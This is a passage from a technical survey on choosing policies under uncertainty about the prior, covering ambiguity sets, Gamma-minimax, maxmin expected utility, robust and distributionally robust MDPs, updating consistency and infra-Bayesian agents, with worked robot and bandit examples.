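An opponent that can choose any prior can devote all of training to environments the designer never expects to meet, including any where the reward is faulty. Most designers know enough to rule out some priors. Someone building a delivery robot, for example, may be sure that pavements are icy on between 1% and 30% of winter days but be unable to justify a single figure within that range. Training on a single prior would assume more than this designer knows, while preparing for every prior would ignore the range they are sure of.

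Leonard Savage held that a single person always has some beliefs to act on, but he accepted that these beliefs can be vague. In a 1957 letter to Karl Popper, quoted by Hansen and Sargent in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, he wrote that people can state precise probabilities in some situations but not in others. He added that if he knew a good mathematical model of vagueness, "I would adopt it, but I despair of finding one."

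An ambiguity set is one candidate. The designer picks a baseline prior β₀, which is a best single guess, and a set B of priors around it that also seem plausible. The robust policy solves

max_π min_{β in B} U(π, β).

If B contains only β₀, this policy is Bayes-optimal for β₀. If B contains every prior, it is the maximin utility policy from the unrestricted game. The regret version minimises the highest Bayesian regret L(π, β) over B. Li, Dong and Han applied such sets to Markov decision processes in 2024. Villin and colleagues describe that work as learning worst-case distributions within ambiguity sets of subjective priors.

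### Γ-minimax

Statisticians call the general method Γ-minimax, where Γ denotes the set of priors. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, credit it to Herbert Robbins in 1951. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, list James Berger's 1985 textbook, the source of the term minimax-Bayes, among the references on it. The tutorial *Γ-Minimax* places the method between the Bayesian and minimax approaches and motivates it by the difficulty of stating a prior exactly.

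Qiu and Luedtke describe the set by bounds on averages. For each piece of knowledge, the designer chooses a function Φ of the environment and a number c, and requires

Σ β(μ) Φ(μ) ≤ c.

If Φ is 1 in icy environments and 0 elsewhere, the inequality caps the probability of ice, and a second inequality with the sign reversed sets a lower limit. If Φ is the friction of the ground, the inequality caps average friction. When there are infinitely many possibilities, Qiu and Luedtke solve the game on a finite grid of them, then add points to the grid and solve it again. They expected prior knowledge to help most where data are weak, such as when a biologist predicts how many new species a second, larger survey will find.

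A designer can also build the set from knowledge of which parts of the world stay fixed. *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (van Ommen, 2019) considers a lung-cancer diagnosis program that moves to a new hospital. The new hospital may prescribe aspirin by different rules, but the cancer rate and the effect of aspirin on chest pain should stay the same. The set contains every distribution that keeps the fixed parts, so it needs no radius. Which distribution is worst still depends on how the designer scores mistakes. In the paper's small numerical example, the robust probability of disease after one particular observation is 0.59 under squared error and 0.62 under logarithmic loss.

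### Maxmin expected utility

Economists arrived at the same rule by studying choices. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. A correct guess at the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn whose mixture they know.

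No single prior fits this pattern, because black and red in the unknown urn would both need a probability below one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the pattern with a set of priors in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, journal version 1989). If the probability of black in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the known urn.

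Their theorem starts from six axioms about preferences. Four are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, an option at least as good in every state of the world ranks at least as high, and the person is not indifferent between everything. The other two do the new work:

- **Certainty independence.** A person who prefers f to g still prefers f after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure prize.
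- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between f and g, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

The classical theory's independence axiom is stronger because it allows mixing with any third option, and Ellsberg's pattern violates it. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to bet on black or red in the unknown urn. The chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the lottery is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth only $40. The agent that randomised between A and B in the unrestricted game was hedging in the same way.

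Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a unique closed, convex set of priors. The theorem is about consistent choice and doesn't determine which set fits the evidence available to a designer. Gilboa and Schmeidler also state that it bears on Wald's minimax loss rule and not on minimax regret, so it supports only the utility version.

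### Four sets around a baseline prior

The contamination set is the easiest to work with. Nature may replace a share ε of the baseline prior with any prior γ, so that β = (1 − ε)β₀ + εγ. Since utility is linear in the prior,

U(π, β) = (1 − ε) U(π, β₀) + ε U(π, γ).

Only the last term depends on γ, and nature makes it as low as possible by putting all of γ on the policy's worst environment. The objective is therefore

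(1 − ε) U(π, β₀) + ε min_μ U(π, μ).

This is easy to train on, because the training procedure can draw the environment from the baseline prior with probability 1 − ε and otherwise let the opponent choose it. In the original replay method, random environments supplied half of the training. If the method's scores equal true regret and training reaches an equilibrium, its objective is the regret version of this one with ε = 0.5, which is halfway between the average regret and the highest regret.

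The second set limits the total variation distance, ½ Σ |β(μ) − β₀(μ)|, to a radius δ. Here nature can move a total probability of δ from wherever it likes to wherever it likes. It takes the probability from the environments where the policy does best and gives it to the worst one. The lowest utility is

(1 − δ) × (mean utility over the worst 1 − δ of the baseline prior) + δ min_μ U(π, μ).

The third set limits the relative entropy, Σ β(μ) ln(β(μ)/β₀(μ)), to a radius κ. Hansen and Sargent show that the worst prior is then proportional to

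β₀(μ) exp(−U(π, μ)/ξ),

where a larger radius means a smaller ξ. Each environment gains or loses weight smoothly according to how badly the policy does in it. An environment with zero baseline probability stays at zero, so this set offers no protection against environments that the designer left out. Contamination and total variation sets can include them.

The fourth set caps the ratio β(μ)/β₀(μ) at 1/α. The worst prior in this set gives the environments with the lowest utility as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the worst, until the total reaches 1. The expected utility under this prior is the mean utility over the worst fraction α of the baseline prior, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Agarwal and Zhang's bound B on how far test data may be reweighted is the same kind of cap.

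Suppose a policy earns 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8 in five environments that are equally likely under the baseline prior. The table shows how the policy performs under worst-case priors.

| What nature may do | Worst weights (%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.0 |
| Replace 20% of the prior | 36, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 4.2 |
| Move 20% of the probability | 40, 20, 20, 20, 0 | 3.6 |
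| Reach a relative entropy of 0.127 | 39.3, 21.6, 17.6, 11.8, 9.7 | 3.7 |
| At most double any probability | 40, 40, 20, 0, 0 | 3.0 |

All these sets also limit the influence of the walled-off maze, which an unrestricted opponent would always choose. Under contamination, the maze adds zero to every policy's score, so the agent maximises its average under the baseline prior. A nearly hopeless environment, where B earns 0.1 and A earns 0, now shifts the scores by at most 0.1ε, so it can't determine the choice by itself.

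### The two-environment example around a uniform prior

Policy A earns 10 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, while policy B earns 0 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. Suppose the baseline prior is uniform and the total variation radius is 0.1, so the probability p of environment 1 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

A's worst allowed prior is p = 0.4, as it was for the earlier range from 0.4 to 0.8. At that prior, A averages 4 and B only 2.4, so mixing in B lowers the average. The best policy is A alone, and the value of the game is 4.

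As the radius δ grows, A stays best and the value falls as 5 − 10δ, until the set reaches p = 2/7, the prior at which A and B tie. This happens at δ = 3/14, or about 0.214. At every larger radius, the solution is the same as with no restriction on the prior, so the agent plays A with probability 2/7 and the value is 20/7.

With only two environments, all four sets are intervals around p = 0.5, so the same two points correspond to these settings:

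| Measure | Setting that allows p from 0.4 to 0.6 | Setting at which A stops being the only best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation radius δ | 0.1 | 0.214 |
| Contamination share ε | 0.2 | 0.429 |
| Relative entropy radius κ | 0.020 | 0.095 |
| Cap on the probability ratio | 1.2 | 1.43 |

As the radius crosses the threshold, the worst-case value changes smoothly, but the policy switches abruptly from A to the mixture. Under the designer's baseline prior, A averages 5 and the mixture averages 2.86. A slightly larger radius can therefore reduce expected utility under that prior by 43% while barely changing the guarantee.

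In this example, the choice between utility and regret matters only when the set of priors is large. Below the threshold, A is also the minimax regret policy, and above it, the minimax regret policy plays A with probability 5/7.

### Which results still hold

The game still has a value when the opponent is restricted to a closed, convex set of priors. Without convexity, the order of moves can matter. Suppose two experts give environment 1 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and nature must choose one expert's prior. An agent that moves second earns at least 3.2, by playing B against the first expert and A against the second. An agent that moves first can guarantee only 20/7, by playing A with probability 2/7. If the set also includes every weighted average of the experts' priors, nature can choose p = 2/7, which lowers the second mover's guarantee to 20/7 as well. The first mover's guarantee doesn't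 change, because a policy's lowest utility over the larger set is still its utility under one of the two experts.

The policy also keeps its guarantee, but only for priors inside the set. If the true prior lies a total variation distance η outside it, the policy's average utility can fall below the guaranteed value by up to η times the gap between its best and worst utilities. For example, A is guaranteed 4 at radius 0.1 but averages only 3 if p is 0.3.

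The worst single environment no longer gives the worst case, because the prior that puts all its weight on that environment lies outside the set. At radius 0.1, A's highest Bayesian regret is 2.4, at p = 0.4, while its regret in environment 2 is 4. The designer can still test the policy in each environment separately, but then has to combine the results with the formula for the chosen set.

The gap between 2.4 and 4 matters if a robot goes to one place and stays there. Even if the designer was right to give environment 2 a probability of at most 0.6, a robot placed there will still earn nothing every day. Training against this kind of ambiguity set protects the average reward across deployments, or the expected reward before a single deployment.

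A smaller set can make training easier, because the worst-case prior may then have only one best response. At radius 0.1, the worst-case prior is p = 0.4 and its only best response is A, so ordinary training on that prior finds the robust policy. If training uses gradient descent-ascent, the projection step has to return the nearest prior in the set instead of the nearest valid prior.

### Planning with a wrong prior

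In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2019), Sharma, Harrison and colleagues tested adaptive policies against an opponent that could shift the prior only within a set. They thought this was the first framework to make Bayesian reinforcement learning robust to its prior, but Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had already proposed a restricted opponent in 2014.

Sharma and colleagues start from a theorem in finance by Philippe Artzner and colleagues. A risk measure satisfies the rationality axioms called coherence exactly when it equals the worst expected value over some compact, convex set of reweightings. Choosing a coherent risk measure therefore amounts to choosing an ambiguity set. Sharma and colleagues use the mean over the worst fraction α of environments. They first average over the randomness within each environment, so that the measure picks out bad environments rather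 than unlucky episodes.

In the larger experiment, a patient's health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3, and the agent chooses among three treatments at each of four steps. The patient has one of 15 response profiles. The baseline prior gives the first profile a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.0536. With α = 0.2, the opponent can make a profile at most five times as likely as it is under the baseline, so it can raise the first profile's probability to 1 but any other profile's to only 0.27.

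The ordinary Bayesian policy (α = 1) did best when the baseline prior was right, but its results worsened rapidly as the test distribution moved away from that prior. The policy with α = 0.2 was less sensitive to such shifts but earned less reward under the baseline prior. With α = 0.6, the policy gained some robustness and lost only a little reward, which Sharma and colleagues consider an attractive compromise. A common shortcut, reweighting the rewards exponentially, did worse under every distribution they tried.

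Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since each policy optimised performance under the kind of shift used in the test. But the size of the trade-off is informative, and the small loss at α = 0.6 is encouraging. All the tests used the same 15 profiles, so they show robustness to wrong proportions but provide little evidence about unfamiliar patients.

### Choosing the size of the set

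Few people have a view on how large the relative entropy should be, so Giacomini and colleagues suggest asking the designer for a range of averages and choosing the radius that produces it. Suppose a simulator has four friction settings, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which the baseline prior treats as equally likely, and the designer thinks average friction is between 0.45 and 0.55. Of the priors with an average of 0.45, the closest to the baseline gives the four settings weights of about 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. Its relative entropy to the baseline is about 0.025, so the designer should use a radius of 0.025.

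The designer can also set the radius from records of past deployments, provided future deployments resemble past ones. If 50 of 100 deployments were in environment 1, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, which is a total variation radius of 0.1. If 12 of 24 were, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. This still excludes the threshold of 2/7, so A remains the right choice and the designer doesn't need more precise data. It is often easier to compute the threshold first and then ask whether the priors beyond it are plausible than to choose a radius.

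Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the worst-case prior, an idea they trace to the statistician I. J. Good. If the designer finds it absurd, the set of plausible priors is too large. They warn against treating this prior as a belief, because it depends on the payoffs. In their example of choosing between two statistical models, halving the reward for correctly choosing the second model lowers the unrestricted worst-case probability of the first from 0.50 to 0.22. They think this inspection matters most when someone chose the baseline prior for computational convenience. Many simulators have baseline priors chosen this way.

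Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, express caution as an amount of loss. The statistician chooses how much of the minimax guarantee to give up, then minimises average risk under a guessed prior subject to that limit. In the two-environment example, the unrestricted guarantee is a utility of 2.86, so a designer willing to give up 0.86 requires at least 2 in each environment. Under the uniform prior, the best policy that meets this requirement plays A half the time and earns 5 in environment 1, 2 in environment 2 and 3.5 on average.

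Hodges and Lehmann's limit is closely related to contamination, because an optimal policy under the limit also maximises some weighted sum of average and worst-case utility. But the contamination objective selects A alone when ε is below 3/7 and the 2/7 mixture when ε is above it. At exactly 3/7, those two policies and all the mixtures between them score equally. Hodges and Lehmann's limit selects one of these intermediate policies. It seems the better tool when the designer can name a minimum acceptable performance but has no view on how wrong the prior might be.

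### Should the designer average over the priors instead?

A Bayesian may object that a designer who is unsure between several priors should assign them probabilities and take the average. If prior β_k has probability w_k, the expected utility is

Σ w_k U(π, β_k) = U(π, Σ w_k β_k),

so uncertainty about the prior reduces to a single averaged prior. With equal trust in the two experts, the average is p = 0.4. A is then the best policy and earns 4 on average, against 2.86 for the robust mixture. On this view the robust designer pays 1.14 for nothing.

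The usual reply is that the designer doesn't know the weights w_k. Equal weights on priors depend on how the designer lists them, just as equal weights on environments do. If a third expert repeats the first one's opinion, the averaged prior falls to p = 0.33, but the robust policy doesn't change because a duplicate adds nothing to the set. The reply is stronger if the experts have to agree on one policy. A earns only 2 under the first expert's prior, while the mixture earns 2.86 under both, and Savage himself defended minimax for groups whose members disagree.

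The objection is stronger against a single designer who would readily bet at particular odds. It also exposes an awkward feature of ambiguity sets, which replace one precise prior with a precise boundary. A prior just inside the boundary can determine the policy, but it would have no effect if it were just outside.

Hansen and Sargent soften the boundary by charging the opponent ξ times the relative entropy, instead of forbidding it to go beyond a fixed radius. The agent then maximises

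−ξ ln Σ β₀(μ) exp(−U(π, μ)/ξ).

For large ξ this is close to the ordinary average under β₀, and as ξ approaches zero it approaches the utility in the worst environment to which β₀ gives any weight. The formula contains only one prior, so a Bayesian who was fully confident in β₀ but disliked variation in utility between environments could maximise it too. With this form of caution, the two sides can therefore choose the same policy while disagreeing about the reason for it.

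## How are ambiguity sets used when decisions unfold over time?

Policies optimized for the worst prior in an ambiguity set are also called distributionally robust, as in Li, Dong and Han's 2024 paper, *Bayes-Optimal, Robust, and Distributionally Robust Policies for Uncertain MDPs*. Villin and colleagues write that this paper reaffirmed the 2023 finding that worst-case distributions suit domain transfer. Given what the 2023 proofs cover, this remark is not evidence about environments absent from training.

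Most other work on ambiguity in sequential decisions gives nature a different choice. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of plausible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest utility when nature picks the worst of them. Whether nature picks once per episode or again at every step matters a great deal.

### One draw per episode, or a new one at every step

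A small process from Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows the difference. In the start state, the agent has two actions. Each leads either to a good state worth 1 or to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose the agent makes this choice three times per episode, and there are two environments, one with p = 1 and one with p = 0.

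If nature chooses a prior over the two environments, one draw from it fixes p for the whole episode. The agent can choose at random the first time, see whether the action worked, and be right from then on, which earns 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 on average. If nature chooses p again at every visit, the first result is no evidence about the second, and the agent can guarantee only 0.5 each time. If nature also sets the two actions' chances of success separately, it can make both actions fail.

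| What nature chooses | Guarantee with no limits | Guarantee if nature must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A prior over environments, once per episode | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| p, at each visit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each action's chance of success, at each visit | 0 | 1.2 |

In the last column, the limit applies to the weight on the first environment, to p, and to each action's chance of success respectively.

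Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, call the model stationary if a state's parameters stay fixed and non-stationary if each visit brings new ones. They find the stationary model statistically attractive but hard to solve. For finite-horizon problems, they therefore treat a second visit to a state as a visit to a new state.

The stationary model usually describes transfer better. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar building faces the same floor all day, so it can learn from its first skid. New draws at every step make sense for conditions such as gusts of wind, which change while the agent acts.

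### Rectangular sets and backward induction

Researchers use new draws anyway because they make the problem solvable. A set of transition probabilities is rectangular if nature's choice at one state doesn't limit its choice at any other. (Two independent ranges form a rectangle when plotted against each other.) An s-rectangular set can still link the actions within a state, as p and 1 − p do above. In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for every state and action.

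With a rectangular set, the agent can plan backwards from the last step, a method known as dynamic programming. Let v_{t+1}(s′) be the guaranteed utility from state s′ onwards, and let 𝒫_s be the set of plausible transition probabilities at state s. Then

v_t(s) = max_π min_{P in 𝒫_s} Σ_a π(a) [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′) ].

This works because nature can make every later state as bad as possible without limiting its choices at the present one. The worst case for the whole episode therefore combines the worst cases at each state, and each of these is a small problem. If the set is sa-rectangular, every action has its own worst value, so the agent can take the action whose worst value is highest. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise. In the example, either action alone guarantees nothing, but a coin flip between them guarantees 0.5.

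If the true set is not rectangular, the same calculation can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a drone can fly out and back in a wind that blows all day from the east or all day from the west. It earns 1 for each leg with a tailwind, or a sure 0.5 by staying at home. Flying always earns exactly 1, because one of the two legs has a tailwind. But backward induction picks the worst wind for each leg separately, so it assumes a headwind on both, even though the designer knows the wind doesn't reverse halfway. It therefore gives flying a value of 0, and the drone stays at home.

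### Why shared parameters make the problem hard

Many realistic sets have this structure, because one unknown quantity, such as wind or friction, affects many states at once. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) credits Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with separate proofs that the general problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

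The difficulty shows up in a simple example based on logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. We can turn such a formula into a process in which the agent has no choices. The process picks a clause at random and checks its three parts in turn. A check of x₂ comes out true with probability p₂, and a check of not-x₂ comes out true with probability 1 − p₂. The agent earns 1 if all three parts come out false and 0 otherwise.

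Nature chooses p₁, p₂ and so on to minimise the agent's average reward. If some assignment satisfies the formula, nature can copy it and make the average reward 0. Conversely, if the average is 0, every clause must contain a part that is certain to be true, and those certain values form a satisfying assignment. So anyone who could quickly compute the worst case for this process could also quickly solve the logical problem.

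If the set is rectangular, the worst case is easy to compute because nature no longer has to give a variable the same value in every clause. Nature could make x₂ true in one clause and not-x₂ true in another, so the worst case would be 0 for every formula, whether or not it is satisfiable.

Researchers have tried to balance tight estimates against computation time. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from parameters that several transitions share, then loosens the ambiguity set in stages. Each looser set is faster to solve and still gives a valid guarantee, because it contains the original set. On established benchmarks, this approach gave much tighter estimates than the usual method, which puts a separate interval around each transition probability. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* that even approximating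 the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. They identify an exception for sets that bound the deviation by a norm, and they break each of these sets down into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets.

### Nested sets with stated confidence

A plain robust decision process has no place for the designer's sense that some values are more likely than others. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, added it with a sequence of nested sets, each with its own level of confidence. For an unknown parameter at state s, such as the chance that a robot slips at a crossing, the designer lists sets O₁ ⊆ O₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Oₙ and requires

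probability that the parameter lies in Oᵢ ≥ αᵢ,

where the αᵢ rise to 1. Nature may choose any distribution that meets these conditions, independently at each state.

Suppose the designer is at least 50% confident that the slip probability is between 0.1 and 0.2, at least 90% confident that it is between 0.05 and 0.3, and certain that it is at most 0.6. The worst distribution has the highest average these constraints allow, with 50% of the weight on 0.2, 40% on 0.3 and 10% on 0.6. That average is 0.28, whereas an ordinary robust decision process would have used 0.6.

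The agent needs only the average. Xu and Mannor proved that a policy's expected utility under an allowed distribution equals its utility when every parameter takes its mean value. The utility is a sum over possible courses of the episode, and the probability of each course is a product of transition probabilities. Since the parameters at different states are independent and no state occurs twice, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The designer can therefore replace the nested sets with the range of possible means, here 0.07 to 0.28, and solve an ordinary robust decision process. This takes polynomial time under mild technical conditions.

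This step requires independence. Suppose the slip probability is 0 or 0.5, each with probability one half, and the robot has to pass two crossings. If the crossings are independent, it passes both with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56. If they share the same ice, it passes both with probability (1 + 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.63, which can't be calculated from the mean slip probability alone.

Yu and Xu extended the method to sets that are disjoint instead of nested, which suits a crossing that is either dry or icy and rarely in between. Their version also allows linear constraints on averages, and an auxiliary variable lets the designer include information about variance. Backward induction still finds the robust policy. They prove that this policy and the worst-case distribution form a saddle point, so neither the designer nor an adversary choosing the distribution could gain by changing only their own choice.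 In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, their policies outperformed those based on a single estimate, an ordinary robust process and Xu and Mannor's nested sets.

But the theorem about means also implies that the agent can't benefit from learning which environment it is in, because only the means matter. Two designs with the same means lead to the same policy and the same guarantee, even if one is very uncertain and the other exact. An adaptive policy helps by using what happens at one state to predict what will happen at another, and independence across states makes this impossible. In the three-choice example, independence removes the difference between 2.5 and 1.5. Despite the similar names, a distributionally robust decision process of this kind is therefore a poor substitute for an ambiguity set over whole environments whenever the agent has time to learn.

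### Keeping the prior over whole environments

An ambiguity set over whole environments keeps these connections. The environment's identity can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes, and a set of priors as a set of starting beliefs about it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies a finite list of partially observable environments with the same states, actions and observations, which might arise when several experts model the same problem differently. It gives exact and approximate algorithms for finding a single policy that maximises the worst-case reward over the list.

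Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) arrange tasks in groups, which gives the prior two levels, and evaluate policies under the worst belief over groups in an ambiguity set. They wanted to avoid overly cautious policies when the agent isn't told which task it faces. For example, a robot might earn 8 and 6 in two equally likely dry environments, and 4 and 0 in two equally likely icy ones. Its guarantee is 0 if the worst case can be any single environment, but 2, the average over the icy group, if the worst case can only be a group. Capping the icy group's probability at 30% raises the guarantee to 5.5. This grouping protects the robot if icy environments are more common than expected, but not if it always faces the worst icy environment.

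The risk measures that Sharma and colleagues used for their adaptive policies also apply to a prior over whole environments. They contrast this with the more common practice of applying a risk measure to the random reward within a single environment, an approach closely related to a robust decision process.

Backward induction usually fails when the worst case is taken over whole environments. Suppose the objective is the mean over the worst 20% of environments. Which environments belong to that 20% depends on the total reward over the whole episode, so a planner working at the last step can't tell which of them to protect. Wang, Lin and Zhou, in *Policy Gradient Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that coherent risk measures over a Bayesian posterior generally admit no Bellman equation, the recursive formula behind backward induction. They use policy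 gradients instead. Gradient descent-ascent also avoids the problem, because it scores complete episodes and doesn't need to divide the worst case among the steps. It isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, whereas backward induction on a rectangular set solves its easier problem exactly.

### Fitting the set to data

Sets of transition probabilities are usually confidence regions around the observed frequencies. Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that using these regions is needlessly conservative.

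Suppose an action leads to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and 0, and that in 100 trials these states occurred 50, 30 and 20 times. The estimated value is 6.5. A standard 95% confidence region contains all probabilities whose absolute differences from the observed shares add up to at most 0.31. In the worst case, about 0.155 of probability moves from the best state to the worst, which lowers the value to about 4.95. However, the region protects against errors in every direction at once, while the guarantee concerns only the average value of the next state. If the designer starts from a uniform prior over the three probabilities, Bayes' rule gives a 95% chance that this average is above roughly 5.8. A set whose lowest value is 5.8 therefore provides the same 95% assurance for this action.

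Petrik and Russell use Bayesian inference to optimise the size and position of the ambiguity sets, and they prove that the resulting policies are safe. The value of the next state depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the designer can't choose the right set before knowing something about the policy. This safety guarantee also depends on the prior, which an ordinary confidence region does not use.

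Sets based on data shrink as data accumulate, and the robust policy approaches the best policy for the true environment. In the example, increasing the number of trials from 100 to 10,000 reduces the allowed difference from 0.31 to 0.031. An agent that recomputes its set and its policy during deployment can recover some of the learning that rectangular sets rule out. It still won't explore on purpose, because it computes each policy as if the current set were permanent and so assigns no value to shrinking it.

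A designer should shrink the set only if the uncertainty comes from a lack of data about the environment where the agent will act. Running a simulator for a million more steps gives no evidence about how much it differs from the real environment, so a set that allows for that difference should stay the same size.

### When updating undoes the plan

An agent with one prior can update it by Bayes' rule and will still want to follow its original plan. The natural extension to a set of priors is to update each one separately and prepare for the worst of the updated priors. This can make the agent abandon its original plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

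The following example adapts one of Daniel Ellsberg's urns. A robot goes to a dry site with probability 1/3. Otherwise it goes to an icy or a snowy site, and the probability of each is unknown. On arrival it can tell whether there is snow, but it can't tell dry ground from ice. It then chooses between plain and spiked wheels.

| Wheels | Dry | Ice | Snow | Guarantee before arrival | Guarantee after seeing no snow |
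|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Spiked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before arrival, the best plan is to use spiked wheels if there is no snow. The robot then succeeds on both ice and snow, which together have probability 2/3 whatever their proportions. Once it sees that there is no snow, the updated probability of dry ground can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Spiked wheels no longer guarantee any chance of success, so the robot switches to a coin flip. Anyone who expects this switch should count the robot's guarantee before arrival as 1/2 rather than 2/3.

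The plan looked good at first because snow acted as a hedge. The priors that make ice rare also make snow common, and the robot succeeds in snow. When the observation rules out snow, ordinary updating removes the robot's success there from the calculation, so the plan loses its hedge.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to commit to a complete policy in advance and never reconsider it. This happens automatically in zero-shot transfer, because a trained network that maps histories to actions carries out the plan it learned, even if recalculating partway through would produce a different one. The policies of Kleine Buening and colleagues and of Sharma and colleagues are both plans of this kind. The problem returns if the agent replans during deployment.

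Another remedy is to enlarge the set of priors until updating them separately no longer causes a conflict. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed this in 2003, and their condition is again called rectangularity. In the example, the enlarged set pairs every allowed probability of snow with every allowed probability of dry ground given no snow. It therefore includes a prior under which the site is certainly dry, although the designer knows the probability of a dry site is exactly 1/3. The robot now plans the coin flip from the start and carries it out, so it is consistent, but its guarantee is only 1/2.

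Applying a risk measure at every step has a similar effect. If nature can make an outcome up to five times as likely at each step, it can make a sequence of outcomes up to 25 times as likely over two steps and 625 times as likely over four.

The agent can also drop some of the priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1993 that keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. "No snow" is most likely if the remaining 2/3 is all ice, so the robot keeps its spiked wheels, as planned. But if snow paid 0 instead of 1, the best plan would be plain wheels, which guarantee 1/3, and this rule would still switch the robot to spikes. It is safer to find a worst-case prior for the original game and update only that, an approach that follows from the result by Lim and Park described earlier. When snow pays 1, for example, one such prior puts 1/3 on dry ground, 1/2 on ice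 and 1/6 on snow. The probability of ice after seeing no snow is then 0.6, so the robot keeps its spiked wheels, as planned.

The remaining remedy keeps the whole set but also keeps a record of what the ruled-out possibilities were worth. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, works in this way. It replaces each prior by a pair (λμ, b), where μ is here a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The value of a return function f is λ times its average under μ, plus b, and the agent prepares for the lowest value over all the pairs. After an observation L, the update is

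(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f)).

The first step of the update keeps only the histories that agree with the observation. The second step adds to the offset whatever the agent would have earned in the histories that disagree with it. A final rescaling serves the same purpose as normalisation in Bayes' rule.

The offset here is the probability of snow, because the robot always earns 1 on snow. Spiked wheels are then worth the probability of ice plus the probability of snow, which is 2/3 under every prior. Plain wheels are worth 1/3 plus the probability of snow, so at worst they are worth 1/3. The ranking is the same as before arrival, so the robot follows its plan. The calculation requires the agent to know what it would have done and earned on branches that didn't happen, which is easy in this example but could take a lot of computation in a long task.

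### What the infra-Bayesian agent did

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), presents the first working agent of this kind. They built it for problems without states, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees one of finitely many outcomes. The designer can weight the hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, or leave them unweighted and have the agent judge its actions by the worst case among them. The update is linear, so the program needs to store only the corner points of the set.

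As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single weighted mixture of hypotheses for some two-armed bandits, and the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The next test used a bandit whose success probabilities could change at every step, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, so the result is better evidence that a bad prior can do harm than that the infra-Bayesian approach has an advantage over Bayesian methods.

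They also describe the result as lower worst-case regret, but the agent maximises its lowest utility, which is a different aim. Always pulling arm 2 can give an expected regret of 0.3 per step, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that pulled arm 1 with probability 3/8 at each step would never have an expected regret above about 0.19 per step.

The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that succeeds more often also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that a run had 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary prior probabilities for which arm succeeds more often, but none for whether the world was risky.

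| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
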